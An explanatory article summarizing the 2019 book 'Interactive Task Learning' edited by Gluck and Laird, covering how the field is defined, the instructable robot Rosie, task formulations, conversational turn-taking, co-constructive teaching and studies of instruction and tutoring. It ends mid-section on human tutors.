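# "Interactive Task Learning" (2019), edited by Kevin Gluck and John Laird

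## What the book is and how it defines interactive task learning

Interactive task learning (ITL) means learning a new task through exchanges with another agent, usually a teacher, while acting in a world they share. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a robot or a program. A child who picks up a card game from a cousin is doing ITL, and a household robot would be too if it learned to lay the table from its owner's instructions and corrections. *Interactive Task Learning* (2019), edited by Kevin Gluck and John Laird, sets out the idea at length. It is volume 26 of the Strüngmann Forum Reports from MIT Press. Gluck was then a cognitive scientist at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Laird, a professor of engineering at the University of Michigan, has long developed Soar, a cognitive architecture. A cognitive architecture is a fixed general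 design for a mind, with memories and learning mechanisms, on which many tasks can run.

### From a workshop to a book

In 2014 Laird, Gluck and others held a workshop, funded by the US National Science Foundation, to define ITL and gather researchers around it. Laird, Gluck and colleagues published the results in *Interactive Task Learning* (2017), an article in the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* with the same title as the later book. Eleven of the article's thirteen authors also contributed to the book.

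They pointed out that most machine learning research gives the learner a predefined task and has it improve at it, whereas they wanted a learner that acquires the definition. For example, an agent that plays inside a chess program gets a list of legal moves at every turn, and the program detects when the game is over. The agent could play a legal game by choosing moves at random, and it might even become good at chess without ever learning the rules in a form that it could pass on to a person. An agent at a physical board, however, has to set up the pieces, work out for itself which moves are legal, know when it may castle, and recognize a win, a loss or a draw.

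By the time the article appeared, the idea had already been discussed at the Ernst Strüngmann Forum, a foundation-funded series of scientific meetings in Frankfurt. According to the book's preface, a committee met from 22 to 24 April 2016 to refine the proposal and choose participants. The Forum ran from 21 to 26 May 2017. Its participants came from robotics, AI, cognitive modeling, linguistics, psychology and education, and divided into four working groups.

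In the programme for the week, Gluck and Laird set each group a central question. The knowledge group was to ask what a learner must acquire to master a new task and what it must know beforehand. The interaction group was to consider the most natural and effective ways for people, robots and programs to interact during teaching. The instruction group was to ask which teaching principles help when the available teacher may know the task well but have no idea how to teach, or may have only just invented the game being taught. The learning group was to find computational processes that could absorb all this at conversational speed. According to the programme, "No human instructor will stand for giving scores of examples".

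These four topics became the four parts of the book. Chapters 3, 7, 11 and 15 are the working groups' reports, each drafted and finalized by a rapporteur from the group. The other chapters in these parts are papers by individuals or smaller teams. Most of them served as background reading for the meeting, and a few grew out of its discussions. An introduction and a framing chapter come before the four parts, and a chapter on ethics follows them. The Strüngmann Forum asks readers not to treat the group reports as proceedings or consensus documents, since their purpose includes presenting disagreements, one of which is about what ITL is.

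### The editors' case

In 2019 the case for ITL rested on a contrast between how people and artificial agents learn. A person can learn a new game, a new phone or a way to help a disabled relative in a few minutes. Gluck and Laird wrote in the opening chapter, *Looking Forward to Interactive Task Learning*, that the agents of the day were limited to the tasks somebody had programmed them for. Even the agents that learned could learn only one thing, such as chess, Go or a video game, and the editors called them "idiot savants". Laird and colleagues had earlier estimated the work behind Watson, the IBM program that beat human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. It took about a person-century, and its makers tailored its learning and reasoning by hand to that one problem. Nobody will do that much work for each chore a household might think of, and most people who own artificial agents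 will never write code.

The editors also complained that the research community had split into specialties, each working on a narrow capability, while a teachable agent needs perception, language, dialogue, reasoning, problem solving and learning to work together in one system. They saw separate efforts in healthcare, home assistance, education and transport, and thought ITL was the missing link among them. This claim concerns both machines and how to organize research, and the editors admitted that it was controversial.

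In interactive task learning (ITL), a teacher supplies very little data, so the learner has to learn something from every exchange. It also has to be able to use the new knowledge immediately, because a delay of even a few seconds could disrupt the conversation. Laird and colleagues therefore inferred that deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large datasets) and reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) were not the core methods for ITL. This was reasonable for systems that learned each task from scratch through massive practice, but it did not allow for systems like today's large language models, which are first trained on huge amounts of text and can then be given a new task in a few sentences of instruction.

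Gluck and Laird boiled their demands down to three words.

*Pace* means that the learner keeps up with a person. People grasp a new task from a short explanation and one or a few demonstrations. The conversation, the learning and the task must all run at a speed that a human partner can tolerate.

*Persistence* requires that an agent never stop learning. No designer can list in advance everything an agent will need to know, so it must keep adapting over a long period as the world changes, integrating new knowledge with what it already knows and revising its existing knowledge when the new knowledge requires it.

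*Partnering* requires initiative. People help each other without being asked because they can see that help would be useful. The machines of 2019 waited for a command, and the editors wanted them to be more like teammates than tools.

Pace is the easiest of these to test, since one can count demonstrations and time replies. Partnering is the vaguest, because the editors explain it in terms of families, friends and teammates and offer no measure of it. They also think all three share a deeper problem, which is that machines understand little and people understand the machines poorly.

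### Performance, task and experience

*Framing the Problem of Interactive Task Learning*, the book's second chapter, by Mitchell, Garrod and colleagues, gives a way to decide whether a given robot is doing ITL. It describes the problem without proposing a solution. The world it describes contains any number of agents and has a state w(t) at each time t. Each agent has sensors to observe the world and effectors to change it. A robot might have a camera as a sensor and arms as effectors. A phone has a microphone and a speaker, but a web browser also counts as a sensor, and the ability to send a text message counts as an effector.

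A learning problem is a triple ⟨P, T, E⟩, in which an agent improves its performance P at a task T through experience E. If the task is to play Go, the experience might be 1,000 practice games against itself, and the measure of performance might be how often the agent beats a second agent in a 100-game tournament. If a teacher gives advice during the practice games, E changes, which makes it a different learning problem even though T and P stay the same. For a robot that learns to set a table by watching videos of a person doing it, P could be the precision of the final setting minus the number of dishes dropped along the way.

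Interactive task learning (ITL) restricts E, the experience from which an agent learns. The working definition of Mitchell and colleagues covers any process in which an agent improves at a task through experience that consists of sensing, acting and communicating with its world "and crucially other agents in the world". This includes a Go player that takes advice but excludes one that practices alone.

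The 2017 article was about learning what a task *is*. The definition in chapter 2 is broader because it doesn't require the task to be new, so a competent Go player who takes lessons to improve satisfies it. The definition also doesn't specify which party must be human. In *Task Instruction* (chapter 11), Shah, Gluck and colleagues note that early thinking about ITL assumed a human teacher and a machine learner, and that the book deliberately lets either party take either role.

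Mitchell and colleagues then distinguish two parts of the shared world. The task environment consists of the objects an agent uses or creates during the task. The communication channel consists of the sensors and effectors agents use to refer to those objects, through means such as words and pointing. If a robot has put the fork on the right of the plate, the teacher can correct it in the task environment by moving the fork to the left, or through the communication channel by saying "put the fork to the left of the plate". Many teachers do both at once.

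Communication differs from ordinary sensing because it depends on conventions the agents share and can convey things no camera could detect, such as someone's belief that a train is late. But the same thing can be part of both the communication channel and the task. A robot can use its fingers to point at a component and also to fit it. Words are normally part of the channel, but in a language lesson they are what the task is about. A nod, a glance or a long pause before an answer may or may not be a message, so a learner has to work out when its teacher is communicating. Both showing and telling can also be misread. According to the chapter, this ambiguity makes interaction indispensable, because teacher and learner each need a way to find out what the other meant.

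### Why shared knowledge is not enough

A teacher and a learner try to build common ground, which requires more than an overlap in what they know. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of two people looking at two cars in a lot. Each knows that one of the cars is electric, but neither realizes that the other knows it, so they will identify the car by its color or model rather than call it "the electric car."

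For a fact S to serve in conversation between agents A1 and A2, four conditions have to hold:

- A1 knows S.
- A2 knows S.
- A1 knows that A2 knows S.
- A2 knows that A1 knows S.

In the parking lot, the first two conditions hold and the last two fail. When all four hold, S is mutual knowledge, which is the sense of common ground used in the chapter. The chapter does not also require that A1 know that A2 knows that A1 knows S, and so on. It uses "knowledge" more loosely than philosophers usually do, to mean an agent's beliefs, some of which may be false. Two agents can therefore communicate well using a false belief they share.

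No agent can directly check the third and fourth conditions, so people rely on evidence. If two people see a cup and each sees the other looking at it, they can treat the cup as common ground. If one of them is unsure, he can hold it up or point to it. They also remember what they have settled earlier, for example that "the blue car" and "the electric car" refer to the same car. With a robot, it is much less clear what counts as good evidence, because its camera may be aimed at the cup while its software has not detected it.

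*Functional Knowledge Requirements for Interactive Task Learning*, the knowledge group's report by Wray, Taatgen and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of common ground. Global common ground is the background that both parties bring to the lesson. Local common ground is what they establish during it, such as which object "this cup" refers to. Even two strangers from different cultures start with much more global common ground than a person and a machine do.

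### What counts as a task

The triple leaves T undefined, and it fell to the knowledge group to say what a task is. Wray and colleagues suspected that the word has no strict definition and that it names a "cluster concept", with clear instances, clear non-instances and a wide border on which experts disagree. Writing and sending a set of customized emails about an event is a clear instance. Blinking is a clear non-instance. For the cases in between they proposed four marks:

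- A task has a goal, which may be a state to reach, a state to maintain or a way of performing.
- It generally takes several separable steps, which the agent controls.
- Performing it once takes minutes to hours.
- A person can express how to do it, in words or by demonstration, though that person need not be able to do it.

Surfing counts as a task. The surfer wants to ride a wave and follows steps, from choosing the wave to standing up and keeping their balance. A ride lasts a few minutes, and instructors teach surfing for a living. Learning to surf takes days or weeks, but the time limit applies only to the performance. Daydreaming is not a task because it has no deliberate goal, though it may benefit the dreamer. Recognizing a face is not a task either, because it is a single quick step that hardly anyone could explain, but picking out the smiling faces in a picture is.

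The case for excluding an undergraduate degree is more doubtful. Wray and colleagues say that earning one takes too long to be a task, though taking lecture notes and solving an equation along the way are tasks. A degree has a goal and steps, and people advise one another on how to complete it, so only the time limit excludes it. Wray and colleagues do not apply that limit very strictly, since one of their examples of a task goal is continually monitoring a space station for leaks, which can also take a long time. They say that the four marks are not definitive, and it seems best to read the limit as a description of the tasks they hoped to work on first.

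The second mark fades with practice. Learner drivers attend to every step of controlling the car, but after years of driving they no longer think about those steps, and "drive to the market" becomes one step in buying groceries. They return to the old step-by-step structure mainly when they have to teach somebody else, so an expert teacher may have to recover knowledge they no longer consciously use.

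### Where interactive task learning ends

Chapter 3's nine authors did not all accept the definition in chapter 2. Some of them held that ITL requires a teacher who *aims* to make the learner learn faster. Mitchell and colleagues' definition requires only that the learner's experience include communication with other agents. If a beginner at Go improves by playing and chatting with a stronger player who only wants to win, this looks like ITL under the broad definition but not under the narrow one.

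The narrow definition has some merit. Laird and colleagues had argued that a taught agent can learn from so little data because the teacher fits each remark to what the learner needs at that moment. An opponent who is indifferent to a beginner's progress gives no such help, so the argument for fast learning does not apply. The drawback is that the definition depends on the teacher's intentions. An observer cannot always establish these, and many useful informants may not intend to teach. Wray and colleagues left the question open and treated the disagreement as another sign that ITL is itself a cluster concept, whose central cases are agreed on even though its borderline cases are disputed.

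They drew another boundary more firmly, at least for their own chapter. Interaction means an exchange, so they set aside cases with little back-and-forth between teacher and learner, such as single instructions and instructional videos. They also excluded learning from the environment alone, which is how DeepMind's system learned to play Atari video games. By this standard, the robot that learns to set a table from videos has a valid learning problem, with a P, a T and an E, but it is not doing ITL unless it can also interact with a teacher, for example by asking where the fork goes.

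## Rosie, a robot taught new tasks by instruction

Rosie is a program that controls a robot and asks its teacher for help when it does not understand an instruction. Laird's group at the University of Michigan built it on Soar, and the name stands for RObotic Soar Instructable Entity. Laird, Mohan and colleagues, in *Characteristics of the Learning Problem in Situated Interactive Task Learning* (chapter 17), use Rosie as their running example of what a machine has to learn when somebody teaches it a whole task. The teacher instructs it in a restricted form of English, and can also point at things or arrange objects to show what a finished task looks like. Rosie tries out each instruction as it arrives. The group has run it on three robots, including a tabletop arm and a wheeled robot that drives between rooms.

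### What Rosie starts with and what it learns

Rosie starts with a small stock of knowledge. It can pick up a block, put it down, drive along a hallway and detect a few basic spatial relations. Its programmers also gave it the information that objects have a color, a size and a shape, along with general abilities to parse sentences, plan and search for solutions. For games, it needs only two verbs in advance, "move" and "write", according to *Learning Hierarchical Compositional Task Definitions through Online Situated Interactive Language Instruction*, a 2019 doctoral dissertation by Kirk, one of chapter 17's authors.

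The teacher supplies the goal, the legal actions, the states that count as failure, and the words for all of these. When Rosie doesn't know a word, it asks the teacher. For "red", it asks for examples of red objects and learns which part of the color spectrum the word covers. Other words need a definition. If a teacher explaining Sudoku mentions an "empty" square before Rosie has learned the term, Rosie asks what it means, and the teacher can answer, "If a square does not contain a value, then it is empty." The teacher therefore doesn't have to plan the order of the lesson or remember what Rosie already knows.

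One definition can depend on others. In Kirk's lesson on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of pieces one at a time, the teacher says that a clear block may go onto a clear object larger than itself. Rosie asks about "clear" and learns that a location is clear if it is not below an object. It then asks about "larger than", which the teacher defines by comparing volumes. Rosie stores the rule for legal moves only after learning both terms. The teacher describes the goal and sets up the finished stack as an example, and Rosie offers to solve the puzzle.

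Laird and colleagues put the number of tasks Rosie can learn at "over forty" in a sentence covering games, puzzles, household tasks and navigation, and at "over 30" for games and puzzles alone. Kirk's history of the count explains both figures: 11 games in a 2014 paper, 17 in 2016, 40 in a 2019 paper and 60 in the dissertation. Many of the 60 are similar, including eleven Sudoku-type puzzles and nine chess puzzles. Still, Kirk reports that by then the group could often teach a new game without changing the program, which is better evidence of generality than the total.

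### Putting a plate in the pantry

Laird and colleagues use a short household lesson to show how Rosie learns a general skill from one example. The teacher says, "Open the pantry. Move the plate into the pantry. Close the pantry." Rosie carries out each command, and the teacher finishes with "You are done."

Rosie first works out what the three commands were meant to achieve, because replaying them from memory would work reliably only if every later occasion began in the same way. Here, the goal is for the plate to be in the pantry and the pantry to be closed. Rosie can compare the scene before and after, which shows that the plate has moved into the pantry. But if the pantry was also closed at the start, the comparison doesn't show that it should end up closed. Rosie can ask the teacher which features of the final scene matter.

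Rosie then applies explanation-based learning, in which a learner uses what it already knows about causes to explain why an example succeeded and keeps only the features the explanation depends on. Here, closing the pantry achieved one part of the goal and moving the plate achieved the other. Opening the pantry achieved neither part, but it was necessary for putting the plate inside. The plate's color and the other objects on the table are not part of this explanation, so the resulting rules can omit them.

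Rosie stores the experience of the lesson and does this analysis afterward because it needs the complete sequence of steps. Salvucci, Laird and colleagues point out in *Learning Task Knowledge* (chapter 15) that a learner may not have that sequence while the instructions are still arriving.

The result is policy knowledge, meaning knowledge of which action to choose in which situation. Roughly, Rosie learns to open the pantry if it is closed and the plate is outside, to move the plate in once the pantry is open, and to close the pantry once the plate is inside. If the pantry is already open next time, Rosie can skip the first step. All this depends on a correct model of what each action does, without which Rosie could repeat the lesson but not explain it.

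The teacher can also state the goal and leave the steps to Rosie, which then searches for a solution and analyzes it in the same way. On the wheeled robot, if the search fails, Rosie asks for advice, and the teacher suggests actions until Rosie can finish alone or has reached the goal (Mininger and Laird, 2016, *Interactively Learning Strategies for Handling References to Unseen or Unknown Objects*).

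Soar turns the outcome of such reasoning into rules that Rosie can run directly, without interpreting the stored description again. Salvucci and colleagues write that compiled task descriptions run 80 times faster than interpreted ones, citing a 2016 paper by Kirk and Laird. Kirk's dissertation reports an average gain of about 20 times across 17 games. The lower figure seems safer to use because Kirk explains how it was measured. It is based on the time to match all the concepts in a game, excluding the time to parse the sentences. After compilation, this matching took about 13.5 milliseconds on average.

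### Three ways to formulate a task

The pantry lesson began as a list of steps and ended as a goal with rules for reaching it. Laird and colleagues distinguish three ways to formulate a task, and which one is used determines what the learner has to learn.

A *problem space* consists of starting states, goal states, permitted actions and constraints. The idea comes from Allen Newell, a founder of AI who argued that all human goal-directed thinking with symbols takes this form. A learner that knows the problem space can attempt any problem within it by searching for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. This approach suits games and puzzles, and it allows people to teach a puzzle they cannot solve themselves.

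Search is also Rosie's weakness, because a puzzle with many possible positions can take a very long time to solve even after Rosie has learned every rule. A teacher can help by giving advice that is not part of the game's definition, such as telling Rosie to prefer corners to edges in the board game Othello.

A *procedure* specifies the steps and when to take them. Laird and colleagues give the example of a four-layer key lime cake. Few people could find the recipe by searching through possible baking actions, partly because they couldn't define the finished cake precisely enough to know when to stop. But they can follow a recipe and assume the cake will be right if they do every step correctly. The learner has to acquire the order of the steps, any conditions or loops, and perhaps some new actions, such as folding in egg whites.

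A learner that doesn't know why it is performing a step cannot easily recover from a mistake or find a substitute when something changes. People have this problem too. Wray and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Taatgen and others of pilots' procedures for programming an aircraft's flight computer. Some participants learned the usual lists of steps. Others also learned what had to be true before each step and what would be true after it. The second group learned much faster and could solve problems that the original procedures did not cover. Rosie uses similar knowledge of conditions and effects to explain the pantry lesson.

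An *optimization* task adds a quantity to maximize or minimize. In the traveling salesman problem, the goal is to visit every city on a map by the shortest route. The learner needs everything in the problem space plus the measure of distance. No known method finds the shortest route quickly on every large map, so in practice an agent usually settles for a good route and uses distance to guide its search. That makes the task hard to distinguish from a problem space with some search advice.

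### The case against a single learning algorithm

Because there are different kinds of knowledge and a teacher can convey them in different ways, Laird and colleagues conclude that no single learning algorithm will be enough for all ITL systems, and that one system will almost certainly need several.

Reward is the simplest signal, but it conveys little. In the computer game *Black and White*, players trained a creature by rewarding or punishing its actions. If the reward came slightly late, the creature associated it with the wrong action. A verbal definition can convey what "empty" means, which reward does not, but examples work better for teaching somebody to recognize red. Demonstrations can show a goal but rarely show what is forbidden, and the learner has to guess which details matter. Some methods can infer a teacher's aims from demonstrations alone, but they usually need many examples.

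The number of examples a learner needs also depends on its setting. PLOW, an assistant that worked inside a web browser, could learn a task from a single example because it had direct access to the browser's state. A robot with an unreliable camera may need several examples to draw the same conclusion safely. Salvucci and colleagues similarly argue that no single learning process will fit every domain.

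In Kirk's dissertation, Rosie learns goals, legal actions, failure conditions and new terms through one process and stores them in one kind of structure. Kirk presents this uniformity as a contribution because it lets Rosie build one definition out of others and reuse the parts. So a task definition that contains several kinds of things doesn't necessarily need several algorithms.

But Kirk's result applies only to tasks formulated as problem spaces. The process requires that Rosie can already perceive the relevant features and perform the basic actions, and Kirk did not explore how Rosie might learn a good strategy for a game. The case for using several methods is stronger when perception and strategy are included.

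### What Rosie remembers, and where it fails

Rosie shows, on a small scale, what the editors call persistence. It stores definitions in a long-term memory for facts and compiled rules in another memory, so it can reuse a concept such as "three in a row" from Tic-Tac-Toe in Connect-3. When Rosie runs on the wheeled robot, a teacher can tell it that sodas are kept in the kitchen, or tell it to recall where it last saw Alice. According to Mininger and Laird, it can use a search strategy learned during one task in other tasks.

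Kirk measured the benefit by teaching Rosie the same 17 games in 3,000 random orders. As Rosie learned more games, the number of words needed to teach the next one fell by up to a factor of about three. In a larger test with 40 games, the one that benefited most was Killer Sudoku, a Sudoku variant with extra rules about sums. Teaching it took 239 words when it was the first game and less than a third of that after related ones. Games with little in common with the others, such as Frogs and Toads, hardly benefited. Rosie's memories grew more slowly as the lessons accumulated, and its average response time was about 45 milliseconds.

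The conditions were favorable. A script played the teacher and supplied only the concepts that Rosie lacked, whereas a human teacher would have to remember or discover which ones those were. Rosie also received each game's state as symbols instead of through a camera. Kirk chose these games so that old meanings would not interfere with new ones.

In separate tests, Kirk allowed the meanings of a word from different games to conflict. Rosie had learned that "clear" meant uncovered in one game and unmarked in another. When the word came up in Frogs and Toads, Rosie tried both meanings and found that they allowed different numbers of moves. It asked the teacher whether there were two possible actions or one, and the answer determined which meaning applied. If such a question cannot distinguish the meanings, Rosie asks for another example.

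Other limits are harder to get around:

- Rosie accepts only restricted English. Laird and colleagues judged that unrestricted language was beyond the methods of the time.
- It needs reliable perception and action, because it does not reason about the chance that its camera is wrong or its grip has failed. The wheeled robot recognized objects by visual tags, and a person had to load and unload them.
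- It assumes that every instruction is correct. This helps it learn from one example, but it also means that one mistaken sentence can become a general rule. The group was still working on ways to correct such rules.
- In games, it needs to see the whole position, and its actions must have predictable results. It cannot reason freely about past events. Kirk found a way around this for the Knight's Tour, a chess puzzle, by having Rosie mark the latest move with a red knight.

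### How should an agent represent a task?

Two questions that the book left open underlie Rosie's design. Wray and colleagues asked how to represent most tasks formally without assuming a particular kind of agent, so that researchers could exchange tasks and compare their difficulty. They also asked what form of knowledge would transfer most readily to new tasks.

The other question is whether existing cognitive architectures have the right basic building blocks. A teacher may combine some arm movements, name the result "wave", and later want to adjust a single joint. The learner must then be able to break the action into its parts, and nobody knew how small the smallest parts should be. Success in one system also does not guarantee progress in the next. Researchers had combined language understanding and flexible planning in a Soar agent by 1995, but later Soar agents could not routinely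 reuse the combination.

Three individual chapters offer partial answers. Lebiere, in *What People Learn from Instruction*, uses ACT-R, an architecture designed to model human thought, and distinguishes factual knowledge from skills, and symbols from their underlying statistics. Rich, in *An Ontological Perspective on Interactive Task Learning*, divides knowledge into facts about the world, procedures, and knowledge about those procedures, such as how long they take and how to recover from failure. Taatgen, in *The Representation of Task Knowledge at Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, proposes five levels, from clusters of neurons up to whole tasks, with learning and reuse at every level.

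Rich also points out that one can write the same behavior as a plan with steps and conditions or as a single function from situations to actions, and that each form can be translated into the other. But a plan is easier for a teacher to discuss than a single function, because the teacher can point to a step and correct it.

### What large language models change

Large language models (LLMs) have since removed the language barrier, because they can follow instructions in ordinary English. They also bring a great deal of background knowledge to those instructions. An LLM does not normally need to be taught what an empty Sudoku square is, for example, so it can skip many of the questions that Rosie had to ask.

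Background knowledge doesn't always reveal what a particular teacher means, though. Kirk saw a small version of this problem after giving Rosie a table of synonyms and antonyms, which could shorten lessons. In the Tower of Hanoi, the table also let Rosie interpret "clear" as "not filled", using a Sudoku meaning of "filled" that involved numbers. The blocks had no numbers, so the wrong meaning fit the scene. An LLM has far more plausible meanings to choose from, and it too may need to ask the teacher which one is intended.

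LLMs are also the best evidence against the argument for several algorithms. Laird and colleagues treated learning a goal, a recipe, a quantity to minimize and the definition of a new word as different problems. An LLM can take in any of these, though it is trained by a single general method, adjusting a network's connections to improve its output. For tasks that a teacher can put into words, the need for a separate algorithm for each kind of learning now looks much weaker than it did in 2019.

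Their argument holds up better for what happens during and after the lesson. When a user explains a new task to an LLM, the network's connections ordinarily don't change, and the model works from the text of the conversation. To retain the task until next month, the system needs an addition such as a saved note or further training. A saved note is like Rosie's stored definition before compilation, since the model has to interpret it each time. Further training is closer to compiling the task into a skill, but it usually takes more examples and more time than a conversation allows. A robot must also connect the words to what its camera detects and what its arm can do. A system that does all of this still needs more than one way to learn, though it may have a single network at its center.

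## How people teach and talk to one another, and what a machine would need

In a lesson, Rosie accepts restricted English and asks about unknown words. People in conversation do much more, mostly without noticing. The book's contributors from linguistics, psychology and education described how people talk and teach, partly to find out how much of this a machine would have to copy.

### Conversation depends on prediction

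People in conversation take short turns, about two seconds long on average. Levinson, in *Natural Forms of Purposeful Interaction among Humans* (chapter 8), reports that the most common gap between turns across languages is only 100 to 200 milliseconds. Preparing to speak takes much longer, at least 600 milliseconds for a word the speaker has already chosen and about 1,500 for a simple clause. To reply on time, a person must therefore start planning the reply while the other person is still talking.

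Levinson concludes that listeners predict the point of a sentence early, sometimes from its first words, and prepare an answer while listening for signs that the speaker is about to finish. Recordings of electrical activity in the brain support this account, showing that people start preparing to speak as soon as the point of the other person's turn becomes clear.

People normally reply so fast that a silence of more than half a second after a request suggests reluctance. A robot that is still computing its reply can therefore seem unwilling.

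The words alone often don't show what a speaker wants. "Can we lift this?" may be a request for permission to remove something, an offer to help with a suitcase or a question about weight. Levinson thought that inferring such intentions was the hardest part for a machine. He cited a proof by Blokpoel that, unless the possible goals and signals are tightly limited, the inference is intractable, meaning that the computing time quickly becomes impractical as the problem grows. He did not expect any machine to match the speed and depth of human conversation "in our lifetimes".

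That forecast now looks too pessimistic. The proof concerns the general problem, which people face too, so it doesn't show that machines will fail where people succeed. LLMs routinely interpret indirect requests in text. Spoken systems have also become fast. OpenAI reported an average response time to speech of 320 milliseconds when it introduced GPT-4o in May 2024.

Spoken AI systems have found it harder to time their speech well than to speak quickly. In *Talking Turns*, Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025) had people converse with such systems, which sometimes missed the moment to speak, interrupted too aggressively and rarely produced the small "mm-hmm" responses that show a listener is following. Engineers also have no complete theory of human turn-taking to copy. According to an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the rapid pace of conversation still challenges models of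 how people process language.

Levinson also argued that a useful robot doesn't need to be fully humanlike. People adapt well to partners with limited abilities, such as small children, foreigners and dogs. He suggested working out which features of human interaction are essential. People also tend to credit simple machines with more understanding than they have. Levinson saw this as an advantage because it keeps the interaction going, but in a lesson it can hide a misunderstanding.

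Prediction could help a machine learn from what it sees as well as what it hears. In *Early Developing Prerequisites for Human Interactive Task Learning* (chapter 16), Chang proposes a robot that constantly predicts what will happen next and treats a large error as a sign that one step of a task has ended or that it needs the teacher's help. For example, a robot watching someone saw at a carrot would soon predict the back-and-forth motion but not when the carrot will split.

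### Teaching as repair

A teacher and a learner have to agree on more than the meaning of each sentence. In *Interaction for Task Instruction and Learning* (chapter 7), Thomaz, Lieven and colleagues compare the common ground between teacher and learner to a bulletin board that both keep up to date. It covers the relevant state of the world, what the learner knows about the task so far, and the state of the conversation, including whose turn it is. A lesson is needed because the two differ on some of these points. For example, the teacher may know how to glue two boards together when the apprentice doesn't, or they may think "the cup" refers to different cups.

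Thomaz and colleagues write, "Without errors there would be no need for ITL." This is true only if ignorance counts as an error, which is how they use the word. This broad definition is useful because it makes pointing, explaining, demonstrating and correcting all means to the same end, and makes the learner's main job to reveal mismatches.

People have several chances to fix misunderstandings in conversation. Speakers catch some mistakes before saying them and correct others aloud. If a listener stays silent when a reply is due, the speaker has a moment to add something. The listener usually asks for clarification only after that, and a precise question such as "The intersection of Bryant and East Street?" is more efficient than "Where?" Listeners ask for clarification about once every 80 seconds.

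Even skilled adults misjudge what they share with a listener. In experiments by Keysar and others, a speaker could see three cups and the listener only two, and both knew that their views differed. Speakers still often said "the middle cup", though for the listener it was the larger of the two. A robot's and a person's views of a scene differ far more, and the person cannot tell how they differ.

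Thomaz and colleagues therefore want robots to show what they have understood. A robot that replies "got it" after identifying the wrong object does more damage than one that says it doesn't understand, because the teacher carries on as if the robot had understood. Describing the object it has identified works much better. But asking for confirmation at every step makes a lesson tedious, so the robot has to judge when a mistake would be serious enough to justify asking. It could also show its interpretation on a screen or project it onto the table, which would serve the purpose of human feedback without imitating it or interrupting anyone.

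It is sometimes worth letting learners make mistakes. A preschool teacher can give children blue and yellow paint and a picture of a frog, and let them discover that the two colors make green. A carpenter supervising an apprentice at a cutting machine cannot leave as much to discovery, because a mistake could injure the apprentice.

### When teacher and learner shape the task together

Thomaz and colleagues separate the teacher, who knows the task, from the learner. Shah and colleagues think this is too rigid. They propose *co-construction*, in which teacher and learner shape the goal and the steps together, and either may take the lead.

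In one imagined example, a person teaches a robot to clean an old window. The teacher sprays the glass, wipes it with a cloth from top to bottom and puts the cloth on the windowsill. The robot tries to pick up the cloth but its gripper can't hold it, so the teacher hands the robot a sponge. The robot touches the sponge to the glass and then puts it exactly where the cloth had been, copying the positions but not the wiping. The teacher repeats the movement more slowly, and the robot makes a few strokes and stops. The teacher then explains for the first time that it should continue until no cleaner is left on the glass.

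The teacher wanted a clean window from the start, so the teacher and robot mostly worked out how to reach that goal and how to express it. Shah and colleagues add a variation in which the robot contributes more. It finds a spot that the sponge won't remove, suggests that the spot is paint, and asks for another tool. The teacher learns something from the robot, and the task expands to include scraping off paint.

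Shah and colleagues connect this with a 2013 experiment by Menekse and others, in which students read a text on materials science, read it and highlighted sentences, interpreted a graph of the same material alone, or interpreted the graph with a partner. Those who worked with a partner learned the most, followed by those who interpreted the graph alone, those who highlighted, and those who only read. This shows that people learn well by building on each other's ideas, though the same may not be true of robots. Working with a partner is probably also the slowest method, so a plain explanation may be better when a topic is new.

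*From Interactive to Co-Constructive Task Learning* (2023), by Vollmer and colleagues, develops the idea for robotics. Vollmer also co-wrote chapter 11. The paper discusses a proposal by Sigaud and others to let robots that set their own goals also learn from human teachers. In that proposal, a demonstration shows the learner which intermediate goals to reach rather than how to reach them. A robot cannot always assume this. In the window lesson, the learner had to copy the teacher's wiping movement, and it didn't matter where the cloth ended up. A robot needs further exchanges to find out which parts of a demonstration matter.

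### What to put in an instruction

A teacher can prevent some of these misunderstandings by explaining when a step applies and what it should achieve. The flight-computer study that Wray and colleagues cite tested this carefully. A flight management system can fly an airliner for most of a journey once the pilots have entered the route. Pilots learn to operate it from numbered lists of steps, which they find difficult to remember or adapt to a new situation.

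In *The Acquisition of Robust and Flexible Cognitive Skills* (2008), Taatgen, Huss and colleagues taught two of these procedures to university students on a simulator. In the first experiment, 15 students studied the usual lists and 16 studied "context" instructions, which also described the conditions for each step and its result. The usual list began with "Press the LEGS key", which opens the page showing the route. The context version told students to press the key if they wanted to change the route and were not yet on that page.

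After five minutes of study, each student had to solve 36 problems without looking back at the instructions.

| Type of problem | Correct with list | Correct with context |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: one procedure works exactly as taught | 90.4% | 93.8% |
| Medium: both procedures are needed | 77.0% | 91.0% |
| Hard: a complication that the procedures don't cover | 70.4% | 89.9% |

Only the difference on hard problems was statistically clear. The context group was also somewhat faster, taking 24.8 seconds per correct solution compared with 28.7. So the main benefit was flexibility. Students with the list pressed the LEGS key far more often than necessary because it was step one, even though the right page was already open in 32 of 36 problems.

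Taatgen and colleagues explain the result with a computer model of a learner who forgets some of the steps. When the model gets stuck, it tries an action at random. With context instructions, it can then recognize the new situation on the screen and continue from there, but with a list it can't tell which step comes next.

A second experiment, with 40 students, added problems that somebody else had left half finished, some with an error. Overall accuracy was 89.0% with context instructions and 78.8% with lists. The context instructions were also easier to read, which could have explained the difference, so a third experiment, with 100 students, used a plainer version that only added conditions and results to the list. Students with context instructions still solved problems faster (21.3 seconds against 26.5), but they were no longer clearly more accurate (83.9% against 79.9%). A longer explanation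 of how the system worked did not significantly improve on the bare list, and adding screenshots to the context instructions made no significant difference.

In later work, Taatgen reports in *Learning from instructions* that students with context instructions checked the navigation display before finishing in 71% of trials, compared with 46% for the list group. This contradicts the worry that people who read the screen for cues might skip essential checks.

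The participants were students in a laboratory, and the method depends on a display that shows what to do next. A list of steps might work better where the surroundings suggest the wrong action. Still, if a teacher only recites steps, the experiments are a good reason for the robot to ask "When should I do this?" and "What should happen then?"

### What human tutors do

In *What Do Human Tutors Do?* (chapter 12), VanLehn reviewed studies of adults teaching one student at a time and found that tutors mostly explain, watch and correct. Many people, including some participants at the Forum, had expected something more sophisticated. The student usually brings homework, and the tutor decides how to work through it. If the student can't solve a problem, the tutor solves it and explains the steps. Once the student can manage some of the steps, the tutor offers hints and feedback, then gradually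 withdraws this help. Expert tutors explain less than novices and leave more of the work to the student.

Researchers had several theories about what made human tutors special, and most did not survive observation:

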